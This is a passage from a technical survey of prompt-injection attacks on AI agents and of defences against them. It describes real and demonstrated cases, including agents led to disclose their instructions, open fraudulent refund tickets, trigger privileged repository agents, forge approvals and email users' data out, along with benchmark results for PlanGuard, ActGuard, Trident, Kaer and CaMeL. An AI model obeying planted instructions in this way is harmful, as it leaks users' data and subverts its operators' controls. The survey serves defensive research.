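The researchers first worked out which mode the application used and what each collaborator did. The supervisor's prompt prohibited it from revealing its agents or tools, but it described them in general terms when the researchers asked indirectly. They could then address a request to a chosen collaborator and, in the basic mode, get the supervisor to pass it on word for word. Collaborators disclosed paraphrased versions of their instructions and details of their tools. One also opened a support ticket requesting a refund and free credits for the attacker, although its ticket tool was only for solar panel problems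 it could not resolve automatically. This was a demonstration, so nobody paid the refund. In a real company, the loss would depend on whether the person or program handling the ticket checked it.

Unit 42 found no vulnerability in Bedrock itself. Amazon suggested turning on its prompt-attack guardrail, a filter that works separately from the agents' prompts, and the researchers confirmed that it stopped all their attacks. Amazon also recommends Bedrock's default pre-processing step, which classifies a user's input before the agents start work on it.

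The attack was partly adaptive, since the researchers fitted their text to Amazon's standard prompts and used what they learned at each stage to write the next request. But they do not report revising the text to get past the guardrail, so the guardrail has passed only a static test. PIGuard also did well in static tests, then often failed against the adaptive attacks of Nasr and colleagues. Unit 42 gives no success rates, so its study shows that these attacks can work on an unprotected application but not how reliably.

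### Google's Agent Development Kit repository

In August 2026, Pillar Security reported what it called the first practical case of agent-to-agent exploitation in a production environment. The target was the public GitHub repository where Google develops the Python version of its Agent Development Kit. Trail of Bits had already hijacked agents built with this kit, but in this case the weakness was in the automated jobs that Google ran on the repository.

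According to *I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026), the repository had two kinds of agent. One responded when anyone opened a pull request (a proposed change to the code) or an issue (a bug report or a request). The other had more power and responded only to comments from trusted accounts. The public-facing agents commented as "adk-bot", a user account that Google had set up with a collaborator's privileges. An outsider who could get a public-facing agent to post the right comment could therefore start a more powerful agent and write its instructions.

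This is boundary laundering through a GitHub comment. The software checked which account had posted the comment, and the account was genuine, just as the signature on a laundered message is genuine. Limited tool rights did not help much. The agent that sorted pull requests could only read, label and comment on them, but a comment was enough to start the second agent.

Lisichkin reported two such routes to Google in June 2026:

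| | First route | Second route |
|---|---|---|
| Agent open to outsiders | Sorts pull requests | Analyses issues |
| Agent it could start | Answers maintainers' requests and reviews code | Writes code to fix issues |
| Credentials within reach | A temporary GitHub token | adk-bot's long-lived token, a Google API key and a Google Cloud key |
| Remaining obstacle | A maintainer had to merge the change | Google had to import and review the code internally |

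On the first route, the second agent was supposed to use only a set of GitHub tools, but nobody had restricted its built-in tools. It could therefore also run commands on the machine hosting the job, and an attacker could use those commands to steal the job's token. The token allowed its holder to edit other people's comments, dismiss reviews and submit an approving review, but not to change the code. In Lisichkin's scenario, an attacker forges a record of approval on a malicious pull request, which a maintainer might then merge.

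Lisichkin adapted the attack manually. The sorting agent ignored the first attempts because its prompt told it to apply the repository's contribution guidelines. Lisichkin then rewrote the text so that starting the second agent looked like a step in that process, and the sorting agent posted the comment. A similar framing had already defeated Prompt Sandwiching. Lisichkin could also practise in private because the agent's code and the guidelines were public.

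The second route appeared within days of the first report, when Google added new agents to the repository. The agent that wrote fixes could run only two approved programs, but one of them can launch other programs. No rule covered the files the agent wrote. Lisichkin does not describe revising the planted text for this route.

#### Harm and repair

Both routes were demonstrations, and Lisichkin reports no theft from Google and no malicious change to the kit. Lisichkin tested the first route in a copy of Google's setup, using their own account in place of adk-bot. Another researcher had already made the live sorting agent print a marker in a public comment, so the first step worked on the real repository. Pillar's phrase about a production environment applies to that step and the configuration, but Lisichkin did not show the complete chain running on Google's repository. Lisichkin also sent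 Google a log of injection attempts by other people, but did not identify any of them as criminals.

Google accepted the first report within a day and hardened the repository. It credited Lisichkin publicly but paid no reward, because a maintainer would still have had to merge the malicious change and Google does not pay for reports that depend on this kind of deception. Google judged that its internal review reduced the impact of the second route. It had removed the affected jobs by 2 July and confirmed the fix on 21 July. Google also confirmed that the exposed cloud key gave access to services including Vertex AI, its platform for AI models, within a project reserved for managing GitHub. Lisichkin could not determine whether adk-bot's token allowed changes to the main code.

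Google's account of the severity is fair, and Lisichkin agrees that its safeguards kept the repository from being compromised. But the last safeguard depended on a maintainer. The forged approvals were meant to mislead that maintainer, and nobody tested whether a maintainer would have noticed them. Pillar Security's *A WIF Of Fresh Access* describes another attack chain that needed only one agent. An injection in a public issue led, through a different Google tool for GitHub, to editing rights over a whole Google Cloud project.

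These repairs closed specific attack routes, but Google does not expect a final fix. Writing for the company's AI security team in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) says that prompt injection is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on".

### Trusted connections between tools and agents

Attacks have also been demonstrated through MCP, the standard for connecting agents to tools. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) describes one from April 2025 by Invariant Labs, which helped build AgentDojo. A tool server that claimed to offer a daily fact ran beside a genuine WhatsApp server. It later changed its tool description so that the agent would use the WhatsApp tool to send the user's message history to the attacker. Asking the user to approve new tools would not have prevented this, because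 the user had already approved the tool that sent the messages.

In October 2026, press reports described instructions spreading from agent to agent through connections of this kind. The idea appears in *Protocol Pivoting*, a preprint from May 2026. Many companies run MCP alongside Google's A2A protocol, which connects agents to each other, and the designers of each protocol assumed it would operate alone. *Protocol Pivoting* argues that an attacker can enter through one protocol and use the trust between agents to reach abilities available only through the other. In one of its three scenarios, the attacker starts with a tool connection and gains another agent's privileges. The abstract does not mention success rates, attacks on a live company system, or revision of the attacks after failure.

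The press reports covered a more ordinary flaw alongside this argument. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, lists five organisations that fixed it, according to the security researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin: Google, JPMorgan, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital agency and an Indonesian city. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP*, a Russian news report, explains that an attacker could use the flaw in Google's MCP Toolbox to make the server contact internal addresses or arbitrary outside ones. Google rated it 8 out of 10 for severity and fixed it in version 1.5.0.

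The flaw is in how the server handles web addresses. An attacker who had hijacked an agent could exploit it, but the repairs are not evidence that an instruction ever spread between agents at any of the five organisations.

### What criminals are doing

The best-described criminal case is a scam web page containing text meant to make an AI system for reviewing advertisements approve it. Unit 42 reported the case in March 2026 and, according to VPNCentral's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical*, called it the first observed case of its kind. Unit 42 also listed 22 techniques that people were using to build such injections. In May 2026, Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email* reported no more than a handful of confirmed victims of prompt injection.

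Google published a broader count in April. Its researchers searched Common Crawl, a public archive that collects between two and three billion web pages a month. They used software to find familiar phrases, used Gemini to assess whether the text seemed out of place, and had people check the results. The last two steps were necessary because most of the initial matches were articles about prompt injection.

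Much of what remained was harmless or merely self-serving. Some site owners wanted chatbots to change their tone, others to recommend a business, and one tried to lure them to a page that never finished loading. A small number of pages tried to steal data, and some tried to delete the reader's files. Google thought these were mostly experiments or pranks by individual site owners and found little sign of the more advanced methods researchers had published.

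The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google does not give the number of pages behind that percentage, so the growth may be from a very small base. The scan counts planted text whether or not an agent ever followed it. It excludes most social media and would miss unusual wording, so the true amount is probably higher.

According to SmarterArticles, a July report from the security company Check Point recorded a larger increase, with detections of indirect injection rising roughly fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts the company observed. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts would produce about as many detections even if there were no attacks, and the classifier that Paul and Nandy tested wrongly flagged a larger share. A constant error rate would not explain the rise, but a change in the detector or in the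 customers it covers could.

In July, Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* described products on closed criminal forums, with subscriptions from about $150 a month, that generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions. The invitations are the most worrying because some calendars add them automatically, and an assistant may summarise them before the user has done anything. Other products look cruder. One PDF had a blunt order, in a part of the file that an agent might never read, to stop everything and send out the user's spreadsheets.

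Proofpoint, an email security company, calls these methods experimental and says that most reporting on prompt injection still comes from researchers rather than from attacks in the wild. It suspects that criminals have had little reason to change because deceiving people still works well. The sellers are refining their products, but Proofpoint gives no example of anyone revising an injection after it failed against a particular victim.

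Adaptive attacks by criminals would be hard to detect from outside, because an attacker can practise on a private copy, as Lisichkin did, and plant only the version that works. Google's scan began by searching for familiar phrases. It would probably find the instruction in the PDF if someone put it on a web page, but would probably miss a note as ordinary as the one that started the second agent in Google's repository.

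## Checking each action against a trusted plan

A defence can check an agent's actions instead of searching text for suspicious wording. Before each tool call runs, the defence compares it with what the user's request should require and stops it if it doesn't fit. PlanFlip's two defences made a similar comparison for whole plans, whereas the two systems described here check one call at a time.

### PlanGuard

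Gong and Deng (2026), in *PlanGuard*, add a second planner to an ordinary agent. This isolated planner sees the user's request and the tool descriptions, but no emails, web pages or files. It lists the tool calls that the request should need, with the values for each. The agent then works as usual, and software intercepts every call it proposes:

1. If the call exactly matches one on the list, the software runs it.
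2. If the tool's name is not on the list, the software blocks the call.
3. If the name is on the list but the values differ, another model, called the verifier, decides whether the difference is harmless.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of an email, and the email contains an instruction to send a message to someone. The isolated planner was never given the email, so its list of calls doesn't include the tool for sending messages. When the agent tries to send the message, the software blocks the call by checking only the tool's name against the list.

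Suppose the user asks the agent to delete a temporary folder, but planted text causes it to try to delete a system folder instead. The deletion tool is on the list because the user asked for a deletion, so a check of tool names alone would let this call through. PlanGuard also compares the folder with the one on the list, finds a mismatch and passes the call to the verifier.

Blocking every mismatch would cause false alarms, because two models often write the same value differently. In one of the paper's examples, the planner writes a date as "last_week" and the agent writes "lastweek". The verifier cut PlanGuard's false alarms from 27% to 1.0% of harmless cases in one half of the benchmark, and from 38% to 3.3% in the other. The paper gives an overall rate of 1.49% with the verifier, which is below the plain average of 1.0% and 3.3%, and does not explain the weighting.

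Gong and Deng tested PlanGuard on the InjecAgent benchmark, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the backbone model throughout. They told the agent to execute any command it found in a tool's output, so that the model's own resistance to attacks would not hide the effect of the defence. With this instruction, PlanGuard reduced the attack success rate from 73% to zero.

The name check probably explains most of that result. InjecAgent uses 17 tools for the users' tasks and 62 for the attackers' goals, so most of its attacks presumably call a tool that the isolated planner would not list. The score of zero is therefore good evidence about cases like the email, but weak evidence about cases like the folder, where safety depends on the verifier's judgement.

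Gong and Deng did not test an attacker who knew about PlanGuard. They argue that such an attacker would have to get the agent to carry a message to the verifier in the values it passes to a tool, and that fields for dates or amounts would reject the extra text. The body of an email would accept it, however. The verifier also reads the reasoning that the agent wrote after reading the planted text and before making the call.

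PlanGuard adds up to two kinds of model call, one to plan and one to verify. The paper doesn't measure the overhead of these calls or report how many tasks the agent completed. It acknowledges a problem with requests such as "Pay the bill in the email". The isolated planner can list a payment but not the payee or the amount, so the verifier has nothing reliable to check those details against.

### ActGuard

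*ActGuard* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the complete list with a short forecast. With each call, the agent also names one to three tools it expects to use next, and ActGuard compares the next call with that forecast. If the tool is unexpected, ActGuard searches the earlier tool outputs for the passage that caused the change. It doesn't block the call automatically, because the agent may have learned something that changed the task.

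It retrieves the five passages most closely related to the call and hides them one at a time. A small language model estimates how hiding each passage affects the probability of the chosen tool and of the most likely tool in the forecast. Leaving out an adjustment for the length of the tools' names, the score for a passage is

ln(chosen with passage ÷ chosen without) − ln(forecast with passage ÷ forecast without)

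Suppose the agent was forecast to open an attachment but proposes sending an email instead. Hiding one passage lowers the probability of sending from 0.6 to 0.1 and raises that of opening the attachment from 0.2 to 0.7. The passage's score is ln(0.6/0.1) − ln(0.2/0.7), or about 3, so it strongly shifted the agent towards the unexpected tool. A passage that doubled both probabilities would score 0. Any passage scoring above 0 goes to a verifier.

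When the agent uses an expected tool, ActGuard traces the values instead. In the folder example, it would look for the passage that supplied the system folder's name and send that passage to the verifier. Removing this second search raised attack success on one set of tasks from 3% to 24.5%.

If the verifier flags a passage as containing an injection, the software masks that passage and the agent writes its call again. The agent can still read the rest of the document.

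ActGuard's forecast is less trustworthy than PlanGuard's list because the agent makes it after reading outside text, which may let an attacker influence it. Tracing the values of expected calls limits the damage, but either way the verifier makes the final decision.

#### Results on AgentDyn and AgentDojo

The main tests used *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark designed to be difficult for defences that follow a fixed plan. It has 60 tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life, paired with attacks to make 560 cases. Every task requires the agent to change its plan along the way. Each also includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a message on a checkout page that the user must log in first, so an agent that ignores all outside instructions will fail.

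Each cell below gives the rate without ActGuard, followed by the rate with it.

| Benchmark and model | Attack success | Utility, no attack | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini | 51% → 2% | 47% → 48% | 35% → 48% |
| AgentDyn, Gemini-2.5-Flash | 14% → 2% | 5% → 27% | 8% → 26% |
| AgentDyn, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% → 0% | 70% → 60% | 68% → 58% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 34% → 0.4% | 67% → 68% | 37% → 60% |

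The Gemini result is odd, because a defence should not make an agent five times as successful when nobody is attacking it. ActGuard's prompt includes an instruction to keep using tools until the task is finished, which may explain much of the improvement and could also have raised utility in the other rows. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the newest of the three models, few attacks worked even without the defence, and stopping them lowered utility by 10 percentage points.

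The paper does not give a false alarm rate for whole tasks. On AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, about one in eight passages the verifier flagged was harmless. When the researchers used GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-5-mini as the verifier, nearly a third were harmless, and utility under attack fell from 48% to 24%. ActGuard raised the cost of model use by about 26% and the time per task from 54 to 106 seconds.

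Wang, Gu and colleagues tried two attacks designed with the defence in mind. One repeated the planted text many times to crowd the search results, and the other included an instruction for any safety auditor to treat the text as harmless. Neither raised the attack success rate, although heavy repetition made the agent run out of attempts on some tasks. Both attacks used fixed texts, which the attacker did not revise after a failure. The verifier has to accept the ordinary steps a task needs, and the paper did not test a search attack that disguises its action as one of them, the way the attack on Prompt Sandwiching did.

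### Fixed plans and revised plans

ActGuard's short forecasts matched what agents did far more often than complete plans written at the start. Without an attack, the forecasts were right 59% to 72% of the time, depending on the model, and the complete plans 10% to 16%. The comparison favours the forecasts because they can name three tools for a single step, while a complete plan apparently had to get every step right. AgentDyn tasks take about seven steps, and a planner that was right 72% of the time at each step would get all seven right only 10% of the time (0.72⁷). Complete plans may therefore be no less accurate at each step, but their errors accumulate, so a defence that blocks every departure from the plan will stop a lot of legitimate work.

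The results of Li and colleagues fit this explanation. GPT-4o completed 53% of AgentDyn's tasks with no defence and no attack. With Tool Filter, which chooses the permitted tools at the start, it completed 8%. With CaMeL, which turns the request into a fixed program, it completed none. With DRIFT, it completed 30%. According to *ARGUS* (2026), DRIFT derives an expected plan and a checklist of values from the user's request, then examines any departures during the run.

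These weaknesses rarely show on AgentDojo, where only 6 of the 97 user tasks require the agent to replan. With GPT-4o-mini, DRIFT came close to ActGuard there on both utility and attack success. AgentDyn has a different bias. It told every agent to finish without asking the user for confirmation, because agents often stopped to ask, but this also removed the safest option when a new step looks doubtful. Its attacks were also static, so AgentDyn is better evidence of how much these defences reduce utility than of how well they resist attacks.

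### Why replanning is hard to secure

The position paper *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, March 2026) argues that general-purpose agents have to replan. In one example, a user asks for a chart of last week's sales. The agent calls the company's billing service and learns that the address it used has been retired. A useful agent would look up the new address and change its plan, while an agent tied to its first plan would keep making the same failed call.

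A planner could prepare branches for such events, but it cannot foresee every error. For example, when a programmer asks an agent to fix failing tests, each repair can reveal a different fault. Branches also create a new vulnerability, because an attacker who controls the information used to select a branch can choose which one the agent follows.

The policy, meaning the rules about what the agent may do, has the same difficulty. Rules written at the start will often be too strict for one task and too loose for another. A rule that only the user can name a payee would block a legitimate request to pay a bill that arrived by email. A rule that checks only the payee would miss an attack that changes the amount. If the user asks the agent to repay a friend for flowers, the agent may look up the price online, where planted text could inflate it.

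The agent must let new information change its plan, and sometimes its policy, even though an attacker may have written that information. PlanGuard avoids the problem by never revising its list, while ActGuard accepts revisions and relies on a verifier to find the bad ones.

#### Four roles

Xiang and colleagues propose dividing the work as follows:

- The orchestrator writes the plan and the policy, and revises them when necessary.
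- The approver, a kind of critic, reviews each new plan or policy and can ask the user about it.
- The executor turns the plan into specific tool calls.
- The policy enforcer allows or blocks each call.

The executor receives results and refusals and reports to the orchestrator, which may revise the plan in response. In the billing example, the orchestrator would propose replacing the old address with the new one, and the approver would have to decide whether the user's task justified the change.

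Ordinary code can enforce a rule such as "never write outside this folder", but it can't easily judge whether a new data source is relevant to a sales chart. The approver therefore often has to be a language model, which planted text can fool. The proposed solution is to show the approver only a structured record of the change and ask it a narrow question. The approver never reads the web page that prompted the change, so text planted in the page can't reach it directly.

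They also suggest having the agent state the instructions it is about to follow. Software could then trace each instruction to its source and block it, ask the user about it or pass it to a model for review. Some cases would still need a person to decide. For example, a bug report may include instructions for a programmer to run a script that reproduces a fault, and even a perfect model can't determine whether the user would accept the risk of running it.

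They argue that each existing system leaves out part of this design or connects the parts unsafely. Progent gives unfiltered outside text to the model that updates its rules. AgentArmor relies on a model that reads raw text to track where information flows. PFI replaces outside text with placeholders, which is safer but can hide facts the agent needs. DRIFT tries to remove malicious text before its judge decides on a change, but an adaptive attacker might still steer the agent towards a misleading series of actions. ActGuard came later, but the objection to AgentArmor also applies to its verifier, which reads the earlier tool outputs in full.

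The paper reports no experiments, and its central proposal has a gap because a structured record can still contain a value the attacker chose, such as a false address for the billing service. An approver that has not seen the source is harder to persuade, but it has less evidence for telling a false address from a real one.

### Replanning with limited information

*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) calls letting agents replan after reading untrusted text the core flaw, and favours settling the program beforehand. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) offers some support for fixed rules. Its attacker could query the defended agent and revise the planted text after each attempt, but never succeeded in any of four settings. That result used "oracle" policies, presumably rules already known to suit each task. In practice someone has to write those rules, and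 Xiang and colleagues argue that for many tasks nobody can do so in advance.

Two systems from November 2026 try to allow replanning while limiting what an attacker can change. *Trident* (2026) lets its planner learn about outside text only through answers with a fixed set of possible values, such as yes or no. Software charges each answer to a budget measured in bits. It keeps a separate budget for signals that an attacker can trigger, such as a failed query. If the two budgets are β and σ, then for a given request an attacker can choose among at most

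2^(β+σ)

possible courses of action. With a total budget of five bits, that is 32. The limit does not depend on any model behaving well, but it counts the possible outcomes without measuring how harmful they are.

In Trident, a separate model writes the policy without seeing outside text or the planner's requests. In one example, a user asks the agent to deal with a caterer's email. The policy allows one payment of up to $5,000, and the account must come from the company's own records of three approved vendors. The email therefore cannot introduce a new bank account, but it can still inflate the bill up to the limit. On its own 45-task benchmark, Trident completed 54% to 74% of tasks under attack, depending on the model. No tested attack, including adaptive ones, succeeded when a person reviewed doubtful calls.

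In *Kaer*, Mallick, Rose and colleagues (2026) respond to the March paper with a design for systems that have an orchestrator and sub-agents. A sub-agent that fails can only report the failure to the planner by choosing from a fixed list, which includes a missing file and a refused login. The planner then repairs the plan with seven permitted operations, such as retrying a step or giving it to another agent. Software rejects any repair that breaks the policy. With this design, the planner would not see the repair suggested in the false error messages that hijacked AutoGen.

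To test this, the researchers built 14 tasks that require replanning and made the file-reading agent malicious, which gives the attacker more control than a planted file would. They compared Kaer with Magentic-One and ControlValve, a defence that derives the permitted order of agents from the task before work begins. They also tested a version of Kaer that let agents describe failures freely. They calculated each attack success rate from 820 runs.

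| System | Utility, GPT-5.6-sol | Attack success, GPT-5.6-sol | Utility, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Attack success, DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One | 91% | 65% | 84% | 50% |
| ControlValve | 54% | 30% | 54% | 21% |
| Kaer, free descriptions | 74% | 24% | 51% | 28% |
| Kaer, fixed reports | 64% | 8% | 41% | 20% |

The two versions of Kaer differ only in how agents report failures, so the fixed reports explain the fall from 24% to 8% on GPT-5.6-sol. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kaer was hardly safer than ControlValve and completed fewer tasks. Both versions of Kaer completed far fewer tasks than the undefended system. With fixed reports, the planner often needed a fact that no report on the list could express, such as where to find some data.

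In most of the attacks that still succeeded, the malicious agent reported success instead of triggering replanning, and its output carried the planted instruction to the next agent. When Mallick and colleagues had a model check every output, Kaer stopped 97% of such attacks, up from 87%, on both GPT models they tested. The malicious agent could choose its reports to suit its goal, but the researchers did not test one that learned from failed attempts. They acknowledge that an agent could repeatedly report missing inputs to collect other agents' results, as long as the policy allowed it to see them and the repair limit had not been reached.

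## Keeping untrusted text away from every planner

Kaer's fixed reports keep outside text from the planner only when a step fails. A stricter design never lets the planner read outside text. CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, does this for a single agent by having the planner write the whole job as a program before any model reads an email or a web page. In October 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues gave CaMeL to every agent in a team and found that planted text could still take over one of them. After they changed how the agents pass work to each other, no attack in their tests succeeded. However, the change lowered utility on most models, and the attacks used fixed texts.

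### The Dual LLM pattern

CaMeL builds on a design that Willison (2023) proposed in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. The design divides an assistant between two language models and a controller, which is ordinary software. The privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, while the quarantined model reads outside text and has no tools. The controller stores outside text under names such as $VAR1 and shows the privileged model only the names.

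Suppose a user asks for a summary of their latest email. The privileged model outputs instructions for the controller to fetch the email, store it as $VAR1, and have the quarantined model summarise it. The controller stores the summary as $VAR2 and sends the privileged model only a notice that $VAR2 is ready. The privileged model then outputs an instruction to display $VAR2. An instruction in the email can corrupt the summary, but it never reaches a model that can send or delete anything.

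This protection fails if the privileged model ever reads free text from the quarantined model. Willison allowed one exception, for answers that software can check against a fixed list, such as the category of an email. He also warned against chaining, where one prompt's output goes into another prompt, because a planted instruction can be passed along with the output. He called the whole solution "pretty bad" because it is complicated to build and a single mistake can let untrusted text through.

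### What CaMeL adds

The Dual LLM pattern protects the choice of actions but not their details. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, relays an example from the DeepMind researchers. A user asks the assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model makes the plan, but the quarantined model has to extract the address from the notes, and text planted there can make it return the attacker's address instead. The plan then runs as written and sends the document to the attacker.

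In CaMeL, the privileged model is a planner that reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, then writes a program in a restricted form of Python. Some lines call tools, and others call the quarantined model to extract or summarise something. An interpreter runs the program and records where every value came from, for example that Bob's address came from the meeting notes.

The interpreter stores this information in tags called capabilities. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that these tags list a value's sources and the people allowed to read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against security policies. For example, a policy might allow email to known addresses but require checking with the user about any others.

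Somebody has to write and maintain these policies, which is one reason the DeepMind researchers did not consider prompt injection fully solved. They also expected users to tire of approving actions. Narisetty and colleagues point out that CaMeL does not try to prevent harm that consists only of text, so a planted document can still produce a misleading summary.

### Three protected agents and a hijacked team

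In the experiment with the job applicants' details, all three agents ran CaMeL, with GPT-5.2 as both planner and quarantined model. Peters-Gill and colleagues print the programs that the planners wrote, which make it possible to follow the planted text:

1. The orchestrator's planner read the user's request and wrote a program with three steps: get the records from the database agent, have the quarantined model summarise them, and ask the notification agent to send the summary to Julie on Slack.
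2. The database agent's planner wrote a one-line query. The records came back with the planted text among them, but they stayed in a variable that this planner never read.
3. The orchestrator's interpreter received the records as a variable too, and the quarantined model summarised them. The orchestrator's planner saw neither the records nor the summary.
4. The interpreter inserted the summary into the sentence that asked the notification agent to send it. The notification agent's planner read the whole sentence as its user's request. It wrote a program that sent the Slack message and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

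Each of the three agents followed its own program correctly. The boundary laundering happened at step 4, when a quarantined model's output went straight to a planner with tools, which is the chaining Willison warned about.

The weakness was already known in teams of agents without CaMeL. Triedman and colleagues had exploited it with false error messages, and Trail of Bits had described agents as laundering one another's malicious data. The new experiment shows that the weakness persists even when every agent has one of the strongest available defences, but it is a single demonstration without a success rate.

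#### An attack that CaMeL stops in each agent

Protecting the agents individually does prevent some attacks on teams. In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) built a similar team around a staff database with a public and a private table. The attacker can write only to the public table. When an employee with access to both tables asks an ordinary question, the database agent reads the planted text, fetches social security numbers from the private table and gets the orchestrator to have them emailed out. Access controls do not stop the attack, because the employee is allowed to see the private table.

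Without a defence, four of the five models leaked data at least once. Claude Sonnet 4 did not, but an orchestrator running on Sonnet 4 leaked data when its sub-agents ran on the weaker GPT-4.1-mini, which paraphrased the planted instruction in a way that hid its purpose. This combination leaked the data once every 6 to 16 queries on average, depending on the attack and the size of the database.

CaMeL should stop this attack at the database agent, whose planner writes its query before anything comes back from the public table, when nothing in its input calls for querying the private one. Peters-Gill and colleagues tried the attack five times on GPT-5.2 with CaMeL in every agent, and it failed each time. Those five failures are weak evidence by themselves, and less convincing than the reasoning about what the planner can see. In some of the original tests, GPT-4.1-mini, the most vulnerable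 model, leaked about once in seven queries, and at that rate five attempts would all fail 46% of the time.

### Control-flow integrity and the two-case proof

In conventional software security, control-flow integrity means that an attacker cannot push a program onto a path its rules do not allow. Peters-Gill and colleagues adapt the idea to agents. They define a control-flow plan as a program, written in advance, that specifies which tools to call, and in what order, for any values the tools might return. An agent or team has control-flow integrity if it always stays within a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Untrusted data can determine which of the plan's branches runs, but it cannot add a branch.

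A single CaMeL agent has this property. The researchers set out to prove that a team of such agents generally does not. They consider teams arranged as a tree, in which each sub-agent has one parent that calls it like a tool. Their claim is that a tree of two or more agents lacks control-flow integrity if any tool in it returns untrusted data. The proof starts with the agent that has this tool, which must have either a sub-agent or a parent:

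- **It has a sub-agent.** Some user request will make the agent call the tool and then give the sub-agent an instruction based on the result. The sub-agent's plan now depends on untrusted data.
- **It has a parent.** Some user request will make the parent ask this agent for the tool's result, then call the same agent again with an instruction based on the answer. For example, a user might ask who manages Julie and what else that person is working on. The agent's plan for the follow-up question depends on untrusted data.

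The job-applicant attack resembles the case with a parent, except that the follow-up instruction went to a different sub-agent.

#### How much the assumption does

Both cases rely on "some user request" existing, which the researchers justify with an expressivity assumption. They assume that for any two tools an agent has, counting sub-agents as tools, some request will lead the agent to call one and then pass the other something that depends on the result. They call this assumption mild, and it fairly describes ordinary orchestrators, which routinely pass one agent's result to another.

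The theorem's assumption is also very close to its conclusion, because the attack has a route once an agent can put a tool's output into another agent's instructions. A developer could avoid the result by restricting the orchestrator to instructions written in advance. The theorem is therefore most useful for identifying the design choice that causes the problem.

The proof also has a gap, because it treats any dependence on untrusted data as a violation, although the definition allows untrusted data to choose between planned branches. Suppose the orchestrator can add only "yes" or "no" to an otherwise fixed instruction. The instruction depends on untrusted data, but a plan could cover both versions in advance, so control-flow integrity would still hold. The conclusion needs the stronger assumption that the orchestrator can pass on free text and that some such text would make the sub-agent's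 planner write a different program. The summary of job applicants met both conditions.

Even with that repair, the theorem shows only that some combination of request and planted text can break a team. Experiments are needed to measure how often this happens.

### Separate channels for instructions and data

The researchers' solution, multi-CaMeL, gives each call to a sub-agent two parts. In simplified form, the orchestrator's last step in the job-applicant example changes from

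```
notification_agent("Send this to Julie on Slack: " + summary)
```

to

```
notification_agent(
    "Send the text to the named person on Slack.",
    variables={"text": summary, "person": "Julie"})
```

The notification agent's planner reads the sentence and the variable names, but not the summary. It writes a program that fetches the variables and passes them to the Slack tool. An instruction planted in the summary would appear in Julie's message, but no planner would read it.

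The orchestrator's planner has instructions to use the variables for anything that came from a tool, but it can fail to follow them. The interpreter therefore enforces that the sentence does not depend on any tool output. It also keeps the provenance tags attached to values that pass between agents, so that security policies can apply across all the agents.

This rule is enough for control-flow integrity. The user's request determines the orchestrator's program, apart from the model's randomness. The instructions to the sub-agents come from that program and contain no tool output, so trusted text also determines the sub-agents' programs. If we replace each call to a sub-agent with that sub-agent's program, level by level, we get one large plan that untrusted text did not influence.

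The argument covers trees of agents that start each job afresh, but not agents that share a memory or a group chat, where text can reach a planner without passing through a call that the interpreter checks. It also depends on tool descriptions being trusted, although attackers can plant text in them too.

#### Gaps in the tracking

The rule is only as reliable as the interpreter's record of which values depend on which. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found errors in CaMeL's record. Suppose a program sets a variable to "no" unless a customer's balance is high. An unchanged variable then reveals that the balance is high. But CaMeL tags the variable only when the program changes it, so the interpreter treats the unchanged value as public. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that multi-CaMeL inherits this error.

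Garby and colleagues also found that CaMeL treats an untrusted value as trusted once a program inserts it into fixed text. This could matter more for multi-CaMeL, because the orchestrator in the job-applicant attack built its instruction this way. If the new interpreter has the same error, it could approve the sentence that the rule is meant to block. Peters-Gill and colleagues do not discuss this error. Both errors are in the software, so developers could correct them without changing the design of separate channels.

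### Attacks on MultiAgentDojo

To measure how often these attacks work, the researchers adapted AgentDojo into MultiAgentDojo, a benchmark for teams of agents. They divided the tools in each setting among two to four sub-agents under an orchestrator. The office workspace, for example, has an email agent, a calendar agent and a file agent. Pairing each of the 97 user tasks with every attacker goal in the same setting gives 949 cases for each model and defence. The table shows attack success rates.

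| Model | No defence | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The 0.2% is about nine successes in 4,745 cases, all of which involved boundary laundering. In one, a user asked the system to review two people's websites and send them the feedback on Slack. The orchestrator pasted an entire web page, including a planted instruction, into its request to the Slack agent, which then sent a malicious link to someone else. Such successes are probably rare because the orchestrator has to pass the planted text nearly intact to an agent that has the tool the attacker needs.

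Most of the drop from 12.9% comes from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are also the only models on which multi-CaMeL did better than CaMeL in each agent. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any defence, so the benchmark could not show an improvement for it. It may still be vulnerable to adaptive attacks, because the benchmark's attacks used fixed texts, and GPT-5 Mini also scored close to zero before adaptive attacks succeeded against it.

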